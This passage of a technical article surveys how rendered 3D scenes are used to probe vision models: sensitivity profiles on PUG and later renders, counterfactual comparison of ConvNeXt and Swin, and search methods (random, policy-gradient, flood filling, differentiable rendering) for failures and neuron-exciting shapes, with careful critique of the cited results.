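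For such a unit, it makes sense to start with a scene that excites it and change one factor at a time to find levels at which it still responds. The experimenter can then combine those levels in a full grid. With a limit of 1,000 images for unit 217, for example, the experimenter could use 30 to vary yaw, light, ground, coat, size and camera height one at a time. If yaw, light and coat mattered most, four levels of each would make a grid of 64 images, and the remaining images would cover that grid for 15 different dogs.

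## Sensitivity profiles of whole models

Images rendered to test a single unit can also test the whole model. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of images that the model labels correctly. Top-1 accuracy counts a label as correct only if the right class has the highest score, while top-5 accuracy accepts the right class anywhere among the five highest. Researchers also compare embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers, usually from one of the last layers, that summarize an image. Varying one scene factor at a time and measuring accuracy or embeddings gives a sensitivity profile of the model.

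### What accuracy leaves out

A classifier answers "dog" whenever the logit for "dog" is higher than every other logit. Whether it is right at level *v* therefore depends only on whether the margin

*m*(*v*) = (logit of the correct class) − (highest other logit)

is above zero. Suppose unit 217 outputs 10 when a dog faces the camera and 0 when it faces away, and each point of activation adds 0.4 to the dog logit. If the rest of the network contributes a margin of 1, the margin falls from 5 to 1 as the dog turns. The classifier is right at every yaw, so its accuracy curve is flat although unit 217 is strongly tuned. On a cluttered patio that lowers the margin by 2, the same turn takes the margin from 3 to −1, and the classifier gets the rear view wrong. The unit's tuning and its effect on the logit are identical in the two scenes. Plotting the average margin next to the accuracy would show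 this.

Accuracy can also stay flat because new errors are offset by corrected ones. If turning the dogs makes a classifier miss ten it had recognised and recognise ten it had missed, the total doesn't change. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) makes a similar distinction when comparing networks with people. Agreement on which individual images are hard is a much stricter requirement than equal accuracy.

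Embeddings have no such threshold, but a large change in a single unit can be small compared with the distance between two embeddings. If an embedding has 768 numbers and each differs by about 1 between two unrelated images, their embeddings are √768, or about 28, apart. A unit that changes by 5 while the others stay the same moves the embedding by only 5.

### Accuracy by factor on PUG: ImageNet

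In 2023, *PUG* reported the top-1 accuracy of 11 models on each set of images in PUG: ImageNet. The table shows eight of these models. ResNet is a convolutional network, and ViT and Swin are transformers. DINOv2 learned from unlabeled photographs. CLIP learned from captioned photographs and classifies an image by finding the class description that best matches it.

| Model (2023) | ImageNet photographs | Object yaw | Object roll | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
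|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.0% | 22.9% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 82.3% | 45.1% | 25.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 32.8% | 14.1% |
| ViT-Base | 84.3% | 38.0% | 20.5% | 33.0% | 28.5% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| ViT-Large | 85.8% | 52.4% | 28.4% | 46.4% | 42.9% | 34.6% | 8.9% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 56.9% | 34.2% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 47.5% | 28.5% | 43.1% | 35.0% | 30.9% | 6.1% |
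| CLIP ViT-B/32 (2 billion images) | 66.6% | 43.8% | 21.8% | 42.2% | 34.7% | 26.0% | 3.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (400 million images) | 72.8% | 51.8% | 26.4% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

The lowest scores are for light, from 3.3% to 19.1%. Coloured lights account for only part of this, because Meta's team rendered these images in the opera house, which was harder than the average background for at least two models even in white light. One of the seven lights is white, so CLIP ViT-B/32, which averaged 3.3%, could have scored at most 7 × 3.3, or about 23%, in white light, even if it had failed on every image in coloured light. Its average over the 64 backgrounds was 26.0%. The same calculation for CLIP ViT-L/14 gives at most 30%, compared with 33.0%.

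The averages also depend on which levels are tested. PUG: ImageNet rolls and pitches objects by 45, 90, 135, 180, 225 and 270 degrees, so neither set includes the default upright position, though the sets for yaw, texture and light do include the default. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time when an object tilts by up to 30 degrees and 20% of the time beyond that. It would score 20% over PUG's six rolls, but (5 × 80 + 20) / 6, or 70%, over rolls of −30, −15, 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Lower accuracy for roll than for yaw therefore doesn't show that a model is more sensitive to each degree of roll. Plotting accuracy at each level would avoid this problem.

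Low accuracy may also mean that a model doesn't recognise the rendered object at all. To check this, Meta's team looked at ResNet-101's accuracy for each class, which ranged from 100% for soccer balls to zero for submarines, shirts and loupes. The network was right at least once in every other class, so the team infers that its errors there are probably due to the changes in the factors. But one correct answer is weak evidence for this. The accuracy for "locomotive" was 0.31%, which is what one correct answer in 320 images would give.

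*PUG* found no statistically significant relation between accuracy on ImageNet photographs and accuracy on any factor. The correlations ranged from −0.10 for texture to 0.61 for camera roll, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.90. These p-values correspond to a sample of nine models, in which a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderately strong relation could easily go undetected. The table does show that two models can rank differently on photographs and renders, since ViT-Base is more accurate than Swin on the photographs but less accurate on every factor.

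### Newer models on PUG and similar renders

In a master's thesis from the University of Bamberg, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) tested newer models on the same images, mostly using a nearest-neighbour readout (k-NN). This method compares an image's embedding with those of labelled ImageNet photographs and predicts the class from the labels of the closest ones. DINOv3-L, the large version of DINOv2's successor, scored highest at 56.6%, while DINOv2-L reached 52.7% and a ResNet-50 reached 24.4%. The mean over 28 combinations of model and training was 37.5%.

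These figures can't be compared with the 2023 table to measure progress, because the readout is different and each figure covers the whole dataset instead of one factor. An average over all of PUG: ImageNet also gives backgrounds more than half the weight, because they vary in 64 of the 122 images of each asset. Within the thesis, where the method is constant, DINOv3-L scored about four percentage points higher than DINOv2-L, but still far below the 83.3% it reached on ImageNet photographs with the same readout.

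Leinberger also rendered new images in Unreal Engine 5, using objects from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models. One set varies the camera position, material, background, light and fog. DINOv2-L was the most accurate model on this set, at 38.6%. Its accuracy was 43.8% from the best of the four side views but 18.1% from above. Its overall accuracy rose to 52.7% when any answer in the right broad category counted as correct, such as any kind of aircraft for an airliner, so some of its errors came from confusing related classes.

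Training can change the result as much as the choice of model does. With the nearest-neighbour readout, CLIP-B's embeddings scored 8.6% on this set, and 25.7% after the model was trained further on ImageNet labels. The same training lowered DINOv2-B's score from 31.7% to 29.1%. A low score may therefore mean that a model's embeddings don't group images by ImageNet class, even if they contain the information needed to do so.

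A second set gives the objects plain plastic surfaces in various colours. DINOv3-B, a smaller version of DINOv3, scored 26.8% on the first set and 8.2% on this one, while DINOv3-L lost less than two points. DINOv3-B's drop may have little to do with plastic or colour, because the model also fell from 79.2% on ImageNet photographs to 53.8% on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of similar photographs, where DINOv3-L lost only about ten points.

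With a larger sample, the thesis also found a rank correlation between accuracy on ImageNet photographs and accuracy on the new renders, 0.60 for the first set and 0.69 for the plastic one. Many of the entries are versions of the same few networks, so they aren't independent evidence, but the figures suggest that the 2023 sample was too small to detect a real relation. Accuracy on PUG: ImageNet predicted the ranking on the first set much better, with a correlation of 0.89.

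### Counting only the answers that were right at first

A model that copes poorly with renders in general will score low on every factor, whether or not it is sensitive to any of them. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, deal with this by rendering scenes in pairs. One image in each pair has the factor at a reference level, chosen to make recognition easy, and the other has it at level *v*. They then calculate

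*C*(*v*) = (scenes right at both levels) / (scenes right at the reference level).

Suppose model A recognises 80 of 100 objects in the reference pose, and model B recognises 50. After a rotation, A recognises 60, including 56 of its original 80, and B recognises 45, including 42 of its original 50. A is still more accurate after the rotation, but *C*, the share of originally recognised objects that a model still recognises, is 70% for A and 84% for B.

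However, each model is judged on its own set of scenes, and the weaker model's set probably contains the easier ones. Suppose A also recognised B's 50 objects at first and still recognised 46 of them after the rotation. On those shared scenes, A conserves 92% of its answers and B 84%, which reverses their ranking. Computing *C* only on the scenes that both models get right at the reference level would remove this bias.

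Ruiz and colleagues used ThreeDWorld, a simulator from MIT, to build a dataset of 272,000 images showing 92 household objects in a kitchen under 27 lighting environments. In five sets of images, the object turns, the camera circles it, the camera rises from the front to directly overhead, the object shrinks, or another item passes in front of it. They used the dataset to compare ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with the Swin transformer. Versions of the two nearly match in number of parameters, amount of computation and ImageNet accuracy, so this is a fairer test of the two designs than earlier comparisons that used older convolutional networks. They counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five predictions.

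ConvNeXt kept more of its correct answers than Swin, on average, when the camera moved around the object, and by a smaller margin when only the object turned. Moving the camera can also put the main light behind the object, so Ruiz and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt handles lighting changes better too. ConvNeXt did much better on small objects in three of the five pairs of networks, and the other two pairs were close. Swin did better when the obstacle covered the object most fully. These differences were modest compared with the effect of the scene changes themselves. When the camera moved from an elevation of 45 degrees to directly overhead, even the best network, a large ConvNeXt, kept only about 73% of its correct answers.

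In both families, larger networks and those trained on more varied data generally kept more of their answers. The two largest networks had similar reference accuracies with objects at full size, 93.8% for ConvNeXt and 90.5% for Swin, so the difference between their sets of scenes is unlikely to have affected their comparison much. The results cover only these two families, so they don't settle whether convolution or attention generally handles a given factor better.

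### What ResNet-18 relies on

Leclerc and colleagues used 3DB to examine a ResNet-18 that labels 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. They placed objects from 16 classes in 20 panoramic environments, with random positions, orientations and sizes. Average accuracy was five times as high in a factory yard as on a grey pier. The background affected accuracy much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball.

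The team tested a coffee mug in all 408 environments. Accuracy was highest in front of skies, fields and mountains and lowest in rooms and cities, although the network should have done best indoors if it relied on the usual surroundings of mugs. The best backgrounds looked plain, so the team measured how complicated each one was by applying an edge-detection filter and averaging the result. The network misclassified the mug more often on backgrounds with more edges. On some, it named an unrelated object, such as a birdhouse at a pond that had no birdhouse.

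Combining two factors revealed a failure that varying either one alone would have missed. ResNet-18 usually recognised an orange at double size, but it failed at that size in one brightly lit mountain scene.

The team also wrapped everyday objects in the skins of seven animals, including a zebra, a tiger and a crocodile. They tested images in which the network had classified the object correctly with its original surface. The new skins cut accuracy by 90 to 95%, and the network's answers usually fitted the skin better than the shape. The pitcher was an exception, which the network most often classified as a vase. The surfaces of vases vary widely in the training photographs, which may have led the network to rely on their shape.

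This is good evidence that surface texture has a strong effect, but the swap both removes the mug's glaze, which may lower the logit for "coffee mug", and adds stripes, which may raise the logit for "zebra". A plain grey surface would remove the glaze without adding stripes. Comparing the two logits for the original, grey and striped versions would show how much each change contributes.

In the experiment with liquids, the network gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to say "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water moved the answers towards "bucket", and adding milk moved them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". The liquid clearly affects the answer, but the size of its effect on the logits is less certain. The network labelled the mug correctly only 13.4% of the time even when the mug was empty and in an easy pose on a white background.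 The correct label's margin was probably small or negative before any liquid was added, and when several classes have similar logits, a slight change can alter which one ranks first.

### Training on some levels and testing on others

Profiles of trained models don't show whether a weakness comes from the network's design or from gaps in its training data. With a full factorial set such as PUG: Animals, researchers can control those gaps. *PUG* trained a ResNet-50 to name the 70 animals using images from some levels of a factor, then tested it on the remaining levels. The network reached more than 99% accuracy on its training images in every case.

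After training on 50 backgrounds, the network was correct on 80% of the images with the other 14. With only 30 training backgrounds, accuracy on the remaining 34 was much lower. Each species has a single mesh, so even the 80% is for familiar 3D models on new backgrounds. Training on medium animals generalized well to small and large ones, but training only on small animals did not generalize well to larger sizes.

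In another version, the researchers let some of the animals, for example ten, appear on every background during training and withheld the 14 test backgrounds only from the others. Accuracy fell, even though no background was then entirely new, possibly because the 14 backgrounds now appeared in training only with those ten animals. The network could learn that an image with such a background shows one of the ten, which is wrong for every test image. With textures, the same change improved accuracy. Showing a network every level of a factor for a few objects therefore does not reliably improve accuracy, and it can create a new shortcut.

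### Directions in the embedding

An embedding can reveal more than whether a factor matters. It can also show whether the factor has the same effect on different objects. Let *e*(*i*, *b*) be the embedding of animal *i* on background *b*. Moving the animal from background *k* to background *l* changes the embedding by

*v*ᵢ = *e*(*i*, *l*) − *e*(*i*, *k*).

*PUG* compares the changes for two animals by the cosine of the angle between them,

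cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) = (*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ) / (|*v*ᵢ| |*v*ⱼ|),

and averages this over pairs of animals and pairs of backgrounds. If moving from a road to a museum shifts an elephant's embedding by (3, 1) and a penguin's by (2, 2), the cosine is 8 / (√10 × √8), or 0.89. A value of 1 means that the two changes point in exactly the same direction, which *PUG* calls equivariance, and 0 means that they are at right angles. If animal and background have no interaction in the embedding, every animal shifts by the same vector and all the cosines are 1.

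The researchers tested nine vision-language models, including several versions of CLIP. They also applied the measure to the images' captions and to the change in an image compared with the change in its caption.

| Factor changed | Between images | Between captions | Image against caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Texture | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Size | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

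Changing the background shifts the embeddings of different animals in similar directions, but changing the animals' size does not. This may be partly because a background fills most of the picture and looks much the same behind a penguin as behind an elephant, whereas enlarging the animals changes different pixels for each one. The high values for captions are also less impressive than they look, because all the captions follow one template and differ in only a few words.

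The cosine ignores the length of the changes, so a low value can arise in two ways. The embedding may change a lot but in a different direction for each animal, or it may hardly change, in which case the direction of the small change is close to arbitrary. The second case would be near-invariance to size, which is desirable in a classifier. Reporting the average length |*v*| with the cosine would distinguish the two cases.

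### Where models keep spatial relations

PUG: SPAR tests whether vision-language models can identify the positions of animals in an image. In one version, a model chooses between two captions, such as one with an elephant on the left and a camel on the right, and one with the animals swapped. Guessing gives 50%. In 2023, ten models scored between 46.7% and 66.9% across the six variants of the task, and most results were below 60%. With a single animal on the left or right, no model exceeded 52.1%. Recognition errors don't fully explain these scores, because the best model identified 94% of single animals on the plain salt flats.

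Fine-tuning CLIP on the 250,000 captioned images of AR4T barely helped. Its accuracy for one animal on the left or right rose from 49.8% to 50.8%, and for two animals it fell slightly. On ARO, an older test of relations built from photographs, its average rose from 57.3% to 65.4%. But a model can often pick the right caption in ARO without using the image, since the wrong one may be absurd, such as "the grass eating the horse".

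The SPAR scores measure the match between an image's embedding and a caption's, so they don't show whether information about positions is missing from the network altogether. In *SpaRRTa*, Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) looked for this information inside 13 image encoders, using scenes from Unreal Engine 5. Each scene contains a person and two other objects, such as a truck and a tree. The task is to say whether the tree is to the left of the truck, to its right, in front of it or behind it, as seen either by the camera or by the person. The researchers discarded scenes within 15 degrees of the boundary between two answers.

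Small classifiers called probes learned to predict the answer from the output of the encoders, which stayed fixed. The simplest probe uses the average of all the image's patch embeddings, while the most flexible one learns four ways of weighting the patches before it combines them. The table gives accuracy for five of the encoders, averaged over five environments, with chance at 25%.

| Encoder | Camera's view, averaged patches | Camera's view, weighted patches | Person's view, averaged patches | Person's view, weighted patches |
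|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large) | 70% | 95% | 52% | 75% |
| VGGT (large) | 56% | 96% | 44% | 77% |
| DINOv3 | 64% | 94% | 50% | 71% |
| MAE | 60% | 93% | 43% | 71% |
| CLIP | 41% | 63% | 37% | 53% |

Averaging over patches hides much of the information. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16, so a truck that covers six of them contributes only 3% of the average. The weighted probe did better than the simple one, and its larger size (about 77,000 parameters compared with 4,600) does not seem to fully explain the advantage. A third probe, which learns a single set of weights and has only 769 more parameters than the simple one, also did much better than the simple one.

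VGGT is a clear example of how the readout affects a comparison. It is the large DINOv2 trained further to reconstruct cameras and depth. It did worse than DINOv2 with averaged patches but slightly better with weighted patches. A profile based on averaged embeddings alone would have suggested that the extra training made the network worse at spatial relations. Kargin and colleagues also found that in VGGT's later layers, patches on one object draw more information from other objects than they do in DINOv2.

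CLIP's scores are the lowest in the table but well above chance. Its patches therefore carry some information about position, even though its caption choices in SPAR were close to chance. The two tests use different scenes and questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The encoders' accuracy on the person's view correlated moderately with their accuracy at estimating depth (R² = 0.43) and camera pose (R² = 0.34), but hardly at all with their ability to tell aircraft models or flower species apart. As with PUG: ImageNet, a model's success at naming things in photographs poorly predicts these results.

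Each probe was trained and tested in the same environment with the same three objects, so its accuracy measures what it can recover in familiar surroundings, and the main results don't show whether it would work for new objects. The environments also differ in their objects as well as their surroundings, with camels in the desert and taxis in the city, for example, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. Kargin and colleagues conclude that clutter makes the task harder, and from the camera's view most encoders did better in the empty desert than in the city. But from the person's view, with averaged patches, all 13 did worse in the desert. Rendering the same three objects in both places would show whether the surroundings or the objects cause the difference.

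## Searching scene parameters for failures and strongest responses

The grids and samples described so far vary about half a dozen factors, but a face simulator can have 62 adjustable parameters. With only two levels of each, a full grid would contain 2⁶² (about 4.6 × 10¹⁸) images, and 64 GPUs that each render one image per second would need more than two billion years to render them. Random sampling is feasible, but it misses rare combinations. If a failure occurs only when each of ten parameters lies in a particular fifth of its range, one random scene in 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) will show it.

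A search uses the results so far to choose the next scene. It looks for the parameter vector *s* that maximizes *a*(R(*s*)), where *a* is a unit's activation or, for failures, the model's loss. Black-box search needs only the value of *a* for each image. Gradient search also needs the image's derivative with respect to each parameter, which requires a differentiable renderer. Both methods need *a* to change as the scene changes, so a search for a unit's strongest response, like a tuning sweep, should start from a scene that already excites the unit.

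### Random poses and a first comparison of methods

The simplest black-box search draws scenes at random and keeps those that cause errors. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) did this in *Strike (with) a Pose* with six parameters: yaw, pitch, roll and the object's position in three directions. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, including a school bus, a traffic light and a German shepherd. The classifier Inception-v3 recognised 83.2% of renders in ordinary poses, so it could recognise the 3D models. In random poses, its median accuracy across objects was 3.09%.

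The 3.09% figure depends heavily on the range of poses the team chose, and doesn't describe what a camera would see on a street. The random draws included upside-down buses as often as upright ones, and objects so far away that they looked small. Only the object's centre had to stay in the frame, so the picture could cut off part of it. However, confident errors occurred almost evenly across the range of every parameter, while correct answers clustered at certain rotations and close to the camera.

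The team also took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one parameter at a time to random new values. The table gives medians across objects.

| Parameter changed | Share of changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
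| Yaw | 69% | 10.31 degrees |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02 degrees |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17 degrees |

The last column probably overstates how fragile the classifier is in everyday views. The starting poses came from the random draws, where the classifier's median confidence was only 0.41 when it was right, so many may already have been close to an error.

Alcorn and colleagues then tested other networks on poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so this result is almost no evidence that the two networks share specific weaknesses. The result for YOLOv3, which locates objects as well as naming them, is more informative. On 13 objects that it recognized well, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, but on only 19% of those that Inception-v3 had confidently classified correctly.

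To compare search methods, the team looked for poses that would make the classifier give a particular wrong label. One method was random search. Another estimated the slope of the loss *L* for each parameter *w* by finite differences,

[*L*(*w* + *h*/2) − *L*(*w* − *h*/2)] / *h*, with *h* = 0.001,

and then moved all the parameters a small step downhill, since *L* here measures how far the classifier is from giving the chosen label. After 100 iterations, random search had produced the label in 78% of trials and finite differences in 92%. The comparison favours finite differences because it counts iterations instead of images. The team wrote each angle as a sine and a cosine, which made nine parameters, so every step took 18 renders, whereas random search drew one pose per iteration. On the other hand, the target labels were the ones that random search had already produced most often. A third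 method, which used an early differentiable renderer, succeeded in only 32% of trials, but it also had different lighting and image quality, so its score isn't directly comparable.

### A search for faces that a network fails to match

When a scene has dozens of parameters, a search has to use its failed attempts to choose what to try next. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021) presents such a search for face verification. Some of the same researchers later worked on the comparison of ConvNeXt with Swin. In face verification, a network decides whether two pictures show the same person. It computes an embedding of each picture and accepts the pair as a match if the cosine of the angle between the embeddings exceeds a threshold, such as 0.298.

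The faces come from FLAME, a parametric head model built from 3,800 3D scans. Its shape parameters control features such as the width of the face, and a second model supplies parameters for skin texture. The simulator renders the same invented person from the front and in profile, so judging the two images to be different people is always an error.

The search draws parameter vectors from a Gaussian distribution, which it calls its policy. The spread of the distribution is fixed, with a variance of 0.05 for each parameter, and the search learns only the mean μ. Each iteration has four steps:

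1. Draw *K* parameter vectors ρ₁, …, ρ_K from the distribution.
2. Render the pair of faces for each vector and compute the network's loss, which is high when the two embeddings differ.
3. If any loss exceeds the threshold for an error, stop and return that face.
4. Otherwise, move μ towards the vectors that gave above-average losses.

The fourth step is a policy-gradient update. For a Gaussian with variance σ², it is

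μ ← μ + η × (1/*K*) Σ [(ρ_k − μ) / σ²] × (L_k − β),

where L_k is the loss for vector *k*, β is a baseline such as the average loss, and η is the step size. Suppose that μ is 0 for one parameter, and that values of 0.2 and −0.2 give losses of 0.5 and 0.3. With β = 0.4, the terms are (0.2 / 0.05) × 0.1 and (−0.2 / 0.05) × (−0.1), which are both 0.4. With η = 0.1, μ rises to 0.04, in the direction of the higher loss. The formula in the paper differs in one respect. It defines the reward that the search maximises as the negative of the loss, which would lead towards faces that the network matches easily. To find errors, the search has to raise the loss, as it does here.

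### How much better the search was

In the first test, Ruiz and colleagues varied 15 shape and 15 texture parameters, each within two standard deviations of the average. The network was right on 99 of 100 random faces. When they ran the search 100 times, for up to 200 iterations each, its accuracy dropped to 36%.

The 99% is a share of faces, while the 36% is the share of searches that ended without finding an error, and each search could try hundreds of faces. If one random face in 100 causes an error, 200 random faces have a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of including at least one, which is higher than the 64% of searches that found an error. The true rate may be much lower than one in 100, because that estimate rests on a single error, but comparing the two percentages doesn't show that the search is more efficient than random sampling.

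The second test is more convincing. It used four networks and 62 parameters (30 for shape, 30 for texture, plus yaw and pitch). It also included random optimisation, a search that takes random steps. ArcFace and CosFace are loss functions for training face networks, and the other names refer to network designs.

| Network | Errors on uniformly random faces | Random optimisation: runs with an error, out of 100 | Policy search: runs with an error, out of 100 |
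|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 0.1% | 7 | 51 |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 0.1% | 14 | 43 |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 0.2% | 27 | 66 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0% | 4 | 42 |

For every network, the policy search found errors in far more runs than random optimisation did, which is good evidence that learning the mean helps.

The paper's claim of a fourfold gain in efficiency is much weaker. For the first network, the search found 51 errors in 12,587 iterations, or 0.41%, compared with one error in 1,000 for uniform random sampling. A single error is compatible with a true rate from about 0.003% to 0.56%, so the gain could be far larger than fourfold or nonexistent. An iteration of the search can also involve several faces, so the two rates may not be directly comparable. Sampling from a wide Gaussian produced a higher error rate than the search for the same network, at 0.7%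 of faces. However, unless the program clipped them, about a third of the values in that sample lay outside the range allowed elsewhere, so its faces may have been stranger.

The search often failed because it got stuck at the limits of the parameters. Where it succeeded, the faces had recurring features, such as a long nose, a tucked-in jaw, or very pale or dark skin. One shape parameter tucks in the jaw, which hardly changes the front view but is obvious in profile. This may explain why the network failed to match the two views. The network rarely made errors when this parameter was near its average.

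### Mapping the region around a failure

Ruiz and colleagues use flood filling, the method behind the paint-bucket tool in drawing programs, to find out whether the neighbours of a failing face also fail. The algorithm lays a grid over the parameter space around the failure and lists the neighbouring grid points. It takes a point from the list, renders the face at that point and tests the network on it. If the network fails, the algorithm adds the point to the failure region and its untested neighbours to the list. It repeats this until the list is empty.

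With *n* parameters, each point has 2*n* neighbours, one step up or down in each parameter. If the region is a block of 3 by 3 points in two parameters, the algorithm tests those nine points and the 12 that border them. With ten parameters, a block of the same width contains 59,049 points and has another 393,660 bordering it, so flood filling is practical only for a few parameters at a time. It also finds only failures that connect to the first one through neighbouring grid points.

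Ruiz and colleagues mapped the first shape parameter and the first texture parameter. Of the four networks, only ArcFace with CBAM-ResNet50 had a failure region in this map. MobileNet stayed far from the threshold across the whole map, but the search over 62 parameters found errors for it in 42 of 100 runs. A map of two parameters can therefore make a network look much safer than it is.

Both algorithms work for single units if activation replaces the loss. For unit 217, flood filling could start from the best combination of yaw and light direction and find all the connected combinations that keep the activation above half its maximum. *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks* (Tsai and Cox, 2015) used CMA-ES to search for the best stimulus for artificial neurons. CMA-ES is similar to the Gaussian search but learns the shape of the distribution as well as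 its mean, so it can take long steps in directions that have helped and short ones elsewhere. The paper optimised pixels and allowed 100 evaluations per dimension. With the same limit, a search over 62 scene parameters would need up to 6,200 renders, which would take less than two hours at one per second.

### Gradients through a renderer

Black-box methods become impractical when the search can change the shape of the object itself. A mesh with 16,000 vertices has 48,000 coordinates, so a single finite-difference step would take 96,000 renders, more than a day at one per second. A differentiable renderer computes the slopes for all the coordinates together. By the chain rule,

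d*a*/d*s* = (d*a*/d*I*) × (d*I*/d*s*),

where *I* is the image. The first factor, the effect of each pixel on the activation, comes from the network by backpropagation, the calculation that also trains it. The renderer supplies the second factor, the effect of each scene parameter on each pixel.

Edges make the second factor difficult to calculate. Suppose a dog with a brightness of 0.2 covers a share *x* of a pixel, and the lawn behind it has a brightness of 0.5. The pixel's brightness is 0.5 − 0.3*x*, so its slope with respect to *x* is −0.3. A renderer estimates this brightness from sample points, each showing either the dog or the lawn. A tiny movement of the dog doesn't change the brightness at any of these points, so differentiating the brightness at each point gives a slope of zero. Shadow edges cause the same problem.

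One remedy is to soften edges so that colours change gradually across them. *MRD* (Beilharz and Wallis, 2025) explains a more exact method, which splits the slope into an interior term for smooth changes in shading and a boundary term for surfaces that become visible or hidden. The renderer estimates the boundary term by placing extra samples near edges. Beilharz and Wallis use Mitsuba 3, which can do this while path tracing, so the slopes also account for light reflected from one surface to another. Differentiable rasterisers such as PyTorch3D need less computation but leave out this indirect light.

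### Shapes that excite a modelled neuron

*Beyond Pixels* (Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues, 2025) uses a differentiable renderer to find what excites single neurons, rather than what makes a model fail. The neurons are modelled as outputs of a network fitted to recordings from monkey area V4. Earlier work optimised pixels to find a neuron's maximally exciting input, the image that produces its strongest response. *Beyond Pixels* optimises a 3D object instead.

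They start with a sheet or a sphere, in front of a grey background, with a fixed camera and a light near it. Moving each vertex independently could crumple the surface, so they move vertices in groups. Each control point *c*ₖ on the mesh has an offset δₖ and a reach σₖ, and a vertex at position *v* moves by

Δ*v* = Σₖ δₖ exp(−|*v* − *c*ₖ|² / 2σₖ²).

These bell-shaped weights are called radial basis functions. A vertex at the control point receives the full offset, one at a distance of σₖ receives 61% of it, and one at twice that distance receives 14%. The optimiser adjusts the offsets and reaches to minimise

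*L* = −*f*(*I*) + λ_lap *L*_lap + λ_edge *L*_edge + λ_area *L*_area + λ_arap *L*_arap,

where *f*(*I*) is the neuron's response to the image. The other terms are regularisers, penalties that keep the mesh well formed, and each λ sets the weight of one penalty.

| Penalty | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *L*_lap | How far each vertex lies from the average position of its neighbours |
| *L*_edge | How much the lengths of the edges vary |
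| *L*_area | How much the areas of the triangles vary |
| *L*_arap | How far each edge has turned from its original direction |

The last penalty is the squared length of an edge's component perpendicular to its original direction. An edge that began as (1, 0) and becomes (2, 0.5) adds 0.25, and lengthening it further along the first axis adds nothing. The optimiser can therefore stretch the mesh more freely than it can bend it. Because the optimiser balances a strong response against a tidy mesh, another shape may produce a stronger response than the final one.

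The team first tested the method on two simulated cells known to respond most strongly to a Gabor pattern, a set of stripes that fades out towards the edges. The renders reproduced the pattern. One cell's response doesn't depend on phase, the exact placement of the stripes, so different starting points produced different phases for that cell, as expected.

The simulated cells in this test respond to flat stripes and have no preference for depth, yet the method still produced a 3D object for each, because lit folds in a plain surface can look like stripes. A 3D shape that excites a neuron is therefore not evidence that the neuron responds to depth. Testing that would require a flat control with the same outline, as Srinath and colleagues used in monkeys.

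Using the finished mesh, Elumalai and colleagues rotated the object that excited unit 521 and found that the response persisted through moderate turns. They then moved the light over a half-dome in front of the object. The response was strongest when the light was nearly frontal and towards the upper right. The object's curved form was visible at almost every light position, but only some patterns of shading excited the unit.

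The optimiser had shaped the mesh for one viewpoint and a light near the camera, so we should expect strong responses close to those settings. The shift to the upper right is more informative because the set-up doesn't obviously favour it. Optimising a new mesh for each light direction and comparing the strongest responses would test the unit's light preference more fairly.

The results cover only a few neurons, which the team picked by hand because their pixel-optimised images looked like geometric shapes. The 3D objects excited these neurons less than those images did. Elumalai and colleagues attribute this to the lack of texture and colour, which the method doesn't yet optimise, but the penalties may also have reduced the responses. All the responses are predictions from the fitted network, and the team presents the method as a proof of concept. Elumalai gave a talk on it at a workshop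 of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025.

### Matching a response instead of maximising it

The closest later work, by Beilharz and Wallis from another group, starts with a target scene, such as a dragon, and changes a different scene until a network responds to both in the same way. Physically different scenes that produce the same response are called metamers. If a network responds the same way to a dragon and a lump, its response does not depend on whatever distinguishes them.

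Beilharz and Wallis tried this with six networks, changing either the material of an object or the shape of a sphere. In the December 2025 version, 21 of 25 material runs and 15 of 71 shape runs met their criterion for a metamer. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, one attempt to match a dragon produced a spiky blob that narrowly missed the criterion. They conclude that ResNet accepts a very wide range of shapes as dragons.

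The criterion is looser than the usual meaning of "metamer". Beilharz and Wallis first reconstruct each scene by matching pixels and record how similar the network's responses become. Any later run that reaches this similarity counts as a success. For the network VGG and a translucent material, the threshold was a cosine similarity of only 0.600, so a run that reached 0.635 passed although the two responses were still far apart. The shape results have other possible explanations. The cameras also viewed objects from below, which is rare in ImageNet photographs, and the visible background may have revealed the target's outline.

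### Finding an extreme and judging how typical it is

A single scene can disprove a general claim. The claim that unit 217 responds only to dogs is false if one rendered cushion produces an activation of 9, however rare such cushions are. But failing to find such a cushion doesn't prove the claim, because the search may have got stuck, as the face search often did at the limits of its parameters. Repeating the search from several starting points makes a negative result more convincing, but not certain.

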